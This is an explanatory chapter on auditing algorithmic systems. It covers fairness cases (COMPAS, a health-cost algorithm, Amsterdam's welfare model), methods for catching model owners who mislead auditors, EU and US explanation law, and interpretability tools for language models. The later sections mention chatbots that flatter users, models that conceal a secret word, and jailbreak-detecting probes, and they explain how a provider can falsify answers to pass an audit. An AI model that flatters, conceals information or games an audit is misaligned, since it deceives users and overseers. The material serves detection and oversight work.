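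The auditor should report which cues were tested, how many pairs were used, the smallest effect those pairs could have revealed, and what was not tested. For example, the auditor could write that hospital tags and scanner type changed fewer than 1% of answers, and that the audit did not cover background blur, combinations of cues, or images from children. Writing only "no shortcuts found" would claim more than the tests showed.

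## Auditing for discrimination and for a wrongly chosen target

An auditor could test for discrimination in the same way as for a hospital tag, by changing only an applicant's ethnicity and seeing whether the score changes. But a lender that has deleted ethnicity from its records will always pass this test, however badly its model treats one ethnic group. To detect such treatment, someone has to compare how often applicants from each group get loans.

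### A lender that uses only the postcode

Suppose a lender approves everyone in one postcode and refuses everyone else. The city has two groups of equal size, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B live in that postcode, so the approval rates are 80% and 20%.

If the auditor runs SHAP with group membership as an extra column and fills in absent features independently, group membership scores zero. An approved applicant's output is 1, the average output is 0.5, and SHAP attributes the whole difference to the postcode. This explanation is faithful, because the rule uses only the postcode, but it is not evidence that the lender treats the groups equally.

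Filling in absent features realistically does pick up a connection between group and output. Knowing only that someone belongs to group A raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8, but learning the group once the postcode is known adds nothing. SHAP averages 0.3 and 0, so membership of group A gets 0.15 and group B gets −0.15. The difference of 0.3 is half of the real gap of 0.6, because the postcode gets the other half. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of whether explanations serve different groups equally well, warn that proxies can absorb credit in this way and obscure the source of discrimination.

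The problem is immediately visible in the approval rates. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2020 article in which Kusner and Loftus describe the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, under which no group's acceptance rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's. The lender's ratio is 20/80, or 25%. The rule concerns jobs, and a low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, but it is a good reason to investigate.

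An auditor can't tell the cause from the rates alone, because differences in income could produce the same gap. With the explanation, the auditor can identify the postcode as the whole cause and then check whether people in that postcode repay more often than people elsewhere with the same income and debts.

### The COMPAS dispute

Nobody outside the company could trace the cause of a COMPAS score in this way. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that the company, Northpointe, disclosed only the basics of its formula, which includes education and whether a defendant has a job. But ProPublica's journalists could still check the outcomes. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records, counting any score above "low" as higher risk.

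| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Scored higher risk, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low risk, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, among those scored higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

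ProPublica emphasised that black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been scored higher risk. Northpointe replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest. The 63% and 59% in the table roughly support this.

Both were right about the numbers. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, cite proofs that a score can't satisfy both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with the same rearrest rate. The reason is arithmetic. The share of people wrongly scored higher risk, among those not arrested again, equals

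p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

where p is the group's rearrest rate, v is the share of higher-risk scores that prove correct, and t is the share of rearrested people whom the tool scored higher risk. Suppose v and t were both 60% for each group. With the rearrest rates in the table, the tool would still wrongly score 42% of the black defendants who stayed out of trouble, and 26% of the white ones.

Publishing the formula would not have settled this dispute, because someone would still have to decide which kind of fairness matters more. A defendant who would not have reoffended has most reason to care about the chance of a wrongly high score, while a judge may care more that a score means the same thing for everyone.

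ProPublica's data also contained an error that inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting it changes the calibration figures but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica emphasised.

The journalists' attempt to isolate the effect of race is less convincing. They fitted a logistic regression to the scores and found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar criminal records, ages and later arrests. But the regression only approximated COMPAS and left out education and employment, which COMPAS uses, so they couldn't tell from it whether race itself affected the score.

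COMPAS, which uses a secret formula, was right about 65% of the defendants in ProPublica's data. Rudin gives a short list of public rules that is about as accurate on the Florida records. The rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. This is strong evidence that the courts did not need a secret score to get this accuracy, but it doesn't show that the public rules are fairer. If black defendants have more recorded offences, the rules will also put more of them in the higher-risk group, though a defence lawyer could see why and challenge it.

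Both sides also used rearrest as the measure of reoffending. If the police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, some of the predictions counted as correct reflect police behaviour. Loftus and colleagues point out that neither fairness standard prevents a model from preserving a bias already in the labels.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a case in which the label was the main problem. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers had unusually good access to one of them and could see its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, as well as the patients' later health.

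The researchers compared 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider enrolling those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

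To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. This raised the share of black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm used insurance data such as age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race, to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year. It predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost would underestimate black patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty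 getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat black patients.

SHAP could not have found this. If two patients have the same four conditions, but one will cost $8,000 next year and the other $6,200, a perfect cost predictor ranks the first higher, and SHAP might correctly attribute the difference to more specialist visits. Nothing in that calculation involves the patients' health. SHAP would have returned the same numbers if the company had called the output "cost" instead of "risk".

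A doctor reading the explanations might still have become suspicious, for example if visits to specialists raised the score more than kidney disease did. Doctors caught the asthma problem in the pneumonia model in a similar way. But a doctor who was suspicious of one feature would still not have known how much harm the model did, and the auditor could have learned the target more easily by asking the company what it had trained the model to predict.

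Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
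| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of black patients among those selected. It was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so whether it lost accuracy depends on which patients the programme is meant to find.

The doctors who made the final decisions corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

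When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without adding race to the model or changing the training method. This is unusually good evidence that a less discriminatory model was available, though the search for one began with comparing scores with health records, not with studying the model's features.

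### Amsterdam's readable fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city was cooperative and had a serious plan to avoid bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model, with 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds that the city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they could act as proxies.

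The target was less satisfactory. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was partly subjective. If caseworkers had been harsher on one group, the model could learn the same bias. More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

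The city first tested the model on recent applications, and investigators checked its choices without any consequences for the applicants. How the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants compared depended heavily on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
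| Needed no investigation, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, on which Dutch applicants did worse. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is reasonable, since investigators can require applicants to hand over bank statements or can visit their homes.

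The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. To correct the model, the city reweighted the training cases. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. Among the others, it did the reverse. This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

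The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing whom to flag. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, and went back to using caseworkers, despite the biases it had found in their decisions.

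Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off for flagging was probably too low, which raising it could have fixed, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of the bias may have been chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of about three percentage points. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, and a larger sample would have helped show how much of the bias was chance. But the model also failed to reduce the number of investigations, so stopping was easy to justify.

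Readability made the project easier to criticise, which is valuable in a public system. The city could publish the 15 features, and reporters could make up an applicant and see how each detail changed the score. A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, although the council still opposed the model. But people found the biases by counting wrong flags by group, and the failure emerged in the pilot. Readable curves could not show whether past investigations had been fair or whether new applicants would resemble earlier ones.

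An additive model could have helped more in finding the cause. In such a model, the gap between two groups' average log-odds scores is exactly the sum of the gaps from each term. Suppose non-Dutch applicants score 0.60 higher on average, with 0.35 coming from assets, 0.20 from addresses and 0.05 from earlier benefits. The auditor would start with assets and ask whether the label or the way the city recorded assets was unfair to recent migrants.

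Published claims can mislead anyone auditing from documents. Amsterdam's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still says that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chooses applications better than staff do. Both claims came from tests before the pilot. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. Trials without consequences for applicants partly address this problem, but Amsterdam's trial did not predict its pilot's results.

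### When explanations differ between groups

Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The lender approves both, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Approval rates don't reveal this difference, but if both applicants borrowed more, the one penalised more for debt might be refused sooner. An auditor can look for such differences by comparing explanations for similar people in each group, using the same baseline for everyone.

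LIME and SHAP explanations can be less faithful where data are sparse, and Popoola and Sheppard cite research by Begley and colleagues that found lower-quality explanations for demographic minorities. The auditor should therefore measure faithfulness separately for each group. If LIME's simple model differs from the black box's risk score by an average of one point for group A and four for group B, refusal letters to group B are more likely to give the wrong reason.

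The advice in a counterfactual can also be unequal. If refused applicants from group A need an average of £2,000 more income to get a loan and those from group B need £6,000, both groups get a clear explanation, but group B will find it much harder to act on. Neither the approval rates nor a list of important features would show this gap. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, since group B may have applied with lower incomes.

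### What to check first

Popoola and Sheppard recommend starting an audit with outcomes for each group, then turning to explanations. The health-care case is a reason to examine the target first. Obermeyer and colleagues would have found little wrong if they had only compared predicted costs with actual costs. The auditor should ask what the label records, who produced it and who is missing from it. The postcode lender, for example, only knows whether people in one postcode repay, because it has never lent to anyone else.

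The auditor can then compare outcomes between groups using several measures, stating which one matters most and why. The comparison should include combined groups, such as women with a migrant background, since a model can be fair to women and to migrants on average but not to migrant women. In small groups, a gap or the lack of one is weak evidence unless the auditor collects more data.

The auditor can look for proxies by training a second model to guess group membership from the first model's inputs. In the lender's city, a guess based on the postcode alone would be right 80% of the time. Removing the postcode and retraining is a useful test, but other inputs may serve as proxies in its place. Loftus and colleagues note that even someone's choice of words can reveal a lot about their gender or upbringing.

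Explanations are most useful after these checks have found a gap. They can show which features produce it, and so which alternatives to try, such as a different label, fewer features or new training weights. There may be many alternatives, and a bank with 528 almost equally good decision trees has little excuse for using the one with the largest gap between groups. But if the auditor picks the tree with the smallest gap, part of that tree's advantage will be luck, so the final comparison has to use applicants whose data wasn't used to choose it.

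## Auditing a system whose owner may mislead the auditor

Amsterdam published its fraud model's features and let reporters test the model on imaginary applicants. A bank that expects a lawsuit has good reason to be less open. If the bank refuses an applicant and she asks why, it runs an explanation method on a model nobody outside the bank can see and sends her the result. The explanation may be true, but she can't treat it as a record of what the model did, because the bank has a stake in it.

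Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, point out that an applicant could use a bank's honest explanation to prove discrimination in court, so the bank would prefer to give her one she can't contest. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a company can supply harmless-looking post hoc explanations while its decisions stay biased. Even a bank that doesn't lie chooses settings such as LIME's kernel width or SHAP's baseline, so an auditor should fix these in advance.

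### Comparing explanations with decisions

An auditor without access to the model can collect many people's decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refuses nearly everyone with an income under £25,000 and debts over £10,000. If 5,000 applicants share their decision letters, and the bank approved 30 of the 100 who fit that description, the explanation is wrong.

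In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how many cases such an audit needs. They treat a local explanation as a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. The local loss is the share of cases in the region where the rule and the model disagree, which is 30% in the example. The auditor sets a threshold γ at which the local loss becomes unacceptable and wants to estimate how many of the company's explanations reach it.

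The number of cases needed depends mainly on the locality, λ, which is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. The region in the example contains 2% of applicants, so λ is at most 0.02. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an audit that succeeds with a random sample of about

n = Õ(1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²))

cases. Here ε₁ is the allowed relative error in the threshold, ε₂ is the allowed error in the final estimate, and Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The second term is usually much larger. If the auditor wants to detect local losses of 10%, give or take two points, γ is 0.1 and ε₁ is 0.2. That takes about 1/0.02² = 2,500 cases in each region. If the smallest region contains 1% of applicants, the auditor needs roughly 250,000 applicants in total.

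A cleverer method can't avoid this dependence on λ. For any auditor, there is some model and some set of explanations for which a sample of

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases gives an estimate outside the allowed error at least a third of the time. In this lower bound, ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the bound grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, like the upper one. The reason is simple: an auditor can't check a claim about a region without seeing other cases inside it.

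With many features, the regions where each explanation applies can become tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three nested spheres in d dimensions, where the model treats the middle sphere differently from the other two. If an explanation uses a linear rule inside a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data.

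| Number of features (d) | Largest share of the data in the region | Cases needed for one to fall inside, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1/81 | 81 |
| 10 | 1/19,683 | about 20,000 |
| 20 | 1/1,162,261,467 | about 1.2 billion |

In the table's artificial example, each extra feature triples the number of cases. A real bank's explanations could be much easier to check. For example, the rule about income and debts covers 2% of applicants however many other columns the bank has. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check such rules, called anchors, on tabular data with few features. They are more pessimistic about images, where a saliency map is so specific to one photo that its region probably contains almost no other real photos. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP scores don't specify a region or a rule.

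Passing such an audit wouldn't prove that an explanation is honest. A bank that refuses everyone in one neighbourhood could attribute the refusals to incomes and debts that are typical of residents there. This explanation could match nearly all the decisions in that neighbourhood without mentioning the postcode.

### Choosing the questions

The number of cases grows so quickly because the auditor has to wait for suitable ones to turn up. An auditor who can submit made-up applicants can put as many as necessary inside the region. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, suggest this way of checking an anchor's claim that a certain share of cases in its region get the same answer. With n random cases from the region, the auditor's estimate of that share is off by Δ or more with a probability of at most

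2e^(−2Δ²n)

About 740 queries are therefore enough to get within five points with 95% confidence, regardless of how many features the model has. But the auditor needs to know what realistic applicants in that region look like.

The main results in *XAudit* concern an owner who tells the truth, and an auditor who wants to know whether one feature ever changes the model's answer. Suppose a linear model approves an applicant if

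3i − 4d + 2p > 0

where i is income, d is debts and p is the average house price in the applicant's postcode, all on comparable scales. An applicant scores −2.9. The nearest point where the answer changes is straight across the boundary, so the counterfactual raises income by 0.3, lowers debts by 0.4 and raises the house price by 0.2. The house price changes, which shows that the model uses it. If its weight were zero, the counterfactual would leave it alone. One truthful counterfactual settles the question for any number of features, whereas learning the model from its answers alone takes a number of queries that grows as d·log(1/ε), where d is now the number of features and ε the allowed error.

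This result requires a linear model and straight-line distance. With the distance that Wachter and colleagues preferred, a counterfactual can leave out a feature the model uses, so an auditor should ask how the company measured distance.

Other explanations give no such guarantee, but they can still save many queries. A truthful anchor might cover only cases further from the boundary than the applicant, in which case the auditor learns nothing beyond the decision. In an experiment on census data, however, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half. For decision trees, the explanation was the path that a case took through the tree. With a 1,030-node tree on credit-default data, an auditor who saw these paths needed 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random tests that varied only sex.

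Most of this reduction in queries depends on trusting the owner. Checking an anchor to within Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² queries, but finding an effect of size Δ by varying the suspected feature takes only about 1/Δ. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors ignore anchors and test the feature directly if the owner is likely to lie. If all the answers and explanations come from a model that the company doesn't use for its customers, the auditor can't discover the substitution by querying that model.

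### What each kind of access allows

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can verify | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Gaps between groups, and the effect of changing an input if the auditor can choose inputs | That customers get the same answers |
| Outputs and explanations | Whether the explanations fit the decisions | Which of several fitting explanations is the real one |
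| Weights | The model's exact calculation, with explanations the auditor computes independently | That the company uses these weights |
| Training data and labels | What the model learned to predict, and who is missing from the data | That the data are complete and unaltered |

Access to the weights makes the biggest difference to an audit of explanations, because the auditor can then choose the baseline, run SHAP and test the result without relying on the company's word. Training data matter more if the company may have chosen the wrong target. The health-care algorithm's weights, for example, would not have shown that its label was cost. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that only a third party with more access than ordinary users can solve the problem they describe, but they don't specify what kind of access.

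### When the company recognises the audit

A company can also give the auditor better answers than it gives its customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of adverts, which Japanese regulators were searching for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the adverts that came up. The library then looked cleaner to the regulators, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

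A company can hide a gap in approval rates between two groups with very few false answers. If the gap exceeds the allowed limit by g, the company has to falsify at least g times as many answers as there are people in the smaller group. In an audit of 400 applicants, half from each group, two false answers can hide one percentage point of the gap.

One defence is to compare the company's answers with records whose correct answers the auditor already knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that these records must be private. If the company knows them, it can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so a public benchmark gives no protection. With private records, the chance of catching a company depends on how far the recorded answers are from the nearest set that would pass as fair, and on how much error the auditor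 tolerates. In the paper's model, the chance is zero if the records already treat the groups equally, and rises to one as the distance approaches the tolerance.

A stricter tolerance therefore catches more dishonest companies, but the proof assumes that an honest company always passes. In practice, the auditor has to guess how accurate the honest model is. If the records are biased because past loan officers were harsher on one group, a bank that had genuinely corrected its model would also disagree with their decisions and could look dishonest.

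Godinot and colleagues instead hide which cases the auditor will use:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidates, such as 2,000 applicants.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks 400 at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.
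4. The auditor includes a few canaries, which are cases whose real answers the auditor already has, perhaps from using the company's public service. A mismatch exposes the company.

If the company falsifies a share s of the answers, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − qs)^k

Suppose a bank wants to hide 10 percentage points of a gap, and the auditor has five canaries with q at 0.8. If the bank knows which 400 cases the auditor will draw, it can falsify 20 answers, or 5%, with an 18% chance of exposure. If it knows only the 2,000 candidates, it must falsify a larger share in case the sample is unfavourable. For a 95% chance of passing, the paper's formula gives 310 false answers, or 15.5%, which raises the chance of exposure to 48%.

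This is probably too optimistic, because the formula gives a number of false answers that would be enough for the bank but may be far more than it needs. An ordinary sampling calculation suggests a margin of about 7 points instead of the formula's 21, and with that smaller margin the chance of exposure is about 30%. A bank willing to accept a 50% chance of passing would need no margin. The canaries would then expose it no more often than before, but it would fail half its audits.

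Godinot and colleagues report that hiding the cases often roughly doubled the chance of detection on real data, but they calculated this with the same formula. For race in the COMPAS data, the formula's margin is about 11 points and the allowed gap was 8, so the party in the bank's position could not have reached the target even with perfectly equal answers. On a set of online posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, the chance of detection stayed very low even with 50 canaries.

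Hiding the cases is still worth doing because it takes little time. Retrieving an answer from a one-gigabyte database took about a tenth of a second. But adding more canaries may help more. With 20 of them, the auditor would have a 56% chance of exposing the bank in the example, even if the bank knew all 400 cases.

### Proving that an explanation came from the model

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues built ExpProof, which lets a bank prove that an explanation came from its model without revealing the model. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights but keeps them secret. It then sends each applicant a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the explanation correctly from the committed weights. The applicant and the bank each contribute a random number to LIME's sampling, so the bank can't try many samples and send the most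 flattering explanation.

The researchers tested this on small neural networks and random forests. For the neural networks with standard LIME, creating a proof took at most 90 seconds and checking it took 0.12 seconds. This seems practical for a loan decision, though a much larger model would need more computing power.

The proof guarantees that the bank ran LIME correctly, but LIME itself can mislead. If the kernel width is badly chosen, the applicant would get a poor explanation with a valid proof attached. Someone also has to require the bank to take part. Godinot and colleagues note that cryptographic audits usually need the company's active cooperation, which a company with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer.

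### What European law requires

The Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows why an owner's account of its system needs checking. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was "contrary to the facts".

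The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complicated formula or a description of every step is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could comply by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. If the actual profiling produced a different result from the one the person received, the company must explain the difference.

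An expert for the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to let the woman check its account by disclosing its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead ruled that if a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This makes sense because an applicant alone could do little to verify an explanation, but it works only if the regulator has the staff to check what it receives.

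The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A model like Amsterdam's, which picked cases for human investigators, might fall outside it.

The EU's AI Act goes further in some respects, but many of its duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The dates now are:

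| Duty under the AI Act | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking synthetic content | 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks on output from older systems |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation of individual decisions | Probably 2 August 2026, but open to dispute |

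Under the duties in the first row, people learn that AI is involved but not why it reached a decision. The high-risk duties matter more to an auditor, and they include making a system's output interpretable to the organisation that uses it. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems include those for credit assessment and employment. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring model outside these rules for years.

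Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, but it can cover decisions in which a person used the system's output. The amendment did not change the article, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 also stayed the same. On a literal reading, the right already applies. However, the provisions that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so a company could argue that the right covers no systems until then, and the amended text does not settle the question.

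Under the amendment, the EU's AI Office can also fine the operators it supervises for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or worldwide turnover to force a correct answer during an inspection.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty, whether or not they use AI. When they refuse credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require them to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, usually no more than four. A lender could say, for example, that the applicant's card balances were too high compared with their credit limits, but not merely that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

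Such a reason is more useful to most applicants than a list of SHAP scores, but they can't check it because the notice doesn't include the model or other people's decisions. The lender has some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. If the model uses twenty features and the notice has room for four reasons, ranking the features by SHAP score could easily produce different reasons from ranking them by the effect of removing each one. An examiner should therefore ask the lender for its selection method as well as the notices, and rerun that method on a sample of refusals.

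## Reading a language model's internal states and stated reasons

A credit model outputs one score, so an examiner can rank the features behind it. A chatbot outputs hundreds of words, and each one depends on the prompt and the words before it. Suppose a user describes a business plan and the chatbot calls it excellent. SHAP might attribute "excellent" mostly to the words "my plan" and "savings". But it could give the same scores for a chatbot that rates the plan highly and for one that learned in training to please people, because the aim of pleasing people is not in the prompt.

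*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses an extreme case in which models play a game, helping the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without ever writing it. The word is in neither the prompt nor the reply, so no ranking of input words can reveal it.

Changing the prompt is still a good way to explain a specific behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts in *Would this change your answer?*. When they renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. But someone first had to notice the mistake and think of changing the names.

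An auditor with white-box access can also examine a language model's internal states. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through dozens of layers. At each token, every layer takes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and adds to their values. Below, h stands for the list after a particular layer.

### Probes, the logit lens and steering

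A linear probe tests whether h contains information about a concept that the auditor has chosen:

1. Collect texts with labels, such as requests with harmful and harmless intentions.
2. Run the model on each text and record h, often at the last token.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from h, with one weight for each number in h.
4. Test it on new texts, preferably of a different kind.

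In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests, including some with jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into complying). The probes were nearly perfect when tested on other jailbreaks and on harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

A good probe score shows that h contains the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it, as with gender in the face classifiers. The probe may also have learned a shortcut. The harmful and harmless requests in this study came from different collections, and the researchers had to remove differences in formatting, such as closing brackets, that a probe could have used.

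The logit lens needs no labels or training. A language model's last step multiplies the final h by a table U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same table to an earlier layer:

scores = U · h

If "tree" scores highly halfway through a model that never outputs it, the auditor has a lead. The auditor should check that "tree" doesn't score just as highly in an ordinary model given the same prompt. The method shows only single tokens, and early layers may not store information in a form that U can decode.

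Steering tests whether a direction in h affects behaviour. For flattery, an auditor could do the following:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they call for flattery or frankness.
2. Subtract the average h for the frank prompts from the average for the flattering ones. The difference is the steering vector v.
3. In a new conversation, replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
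4. See whether the replies become more flattering, and repeat the test with a random vector of the same length.

If only v has the effect, the direction can influence flattery. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also recommends using values that occur naturally and checking for side effects, since a large enough push will disrupt any model.

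Even a well-controlled edit may not show how the model normally works. The survey cites a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose one number in h tracks whether the user is wrong, but no later layer uses it. Another number could change the reply, but it is always zero. An edit along a direction that mixes the two makes the second number nonzero and changes the reply through a route the model never normally uses. The opposite mistake is also possible, because removing a feature the model does use may change nothing if the model has a backup route.

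### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe or a steering vector, the auditor has to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that XNNTab uses, instead produces a list of possible concepts. It rewrites h as a longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild h from z. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version:

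encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss is the squared error in rebuilding h. The second part adds up the entries of z, so training sets most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each entry of z is a feature with its own column in W_dec. A feature with a value of 3 adds three times its column to the reconstruction. The researchers' preferred version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. They trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

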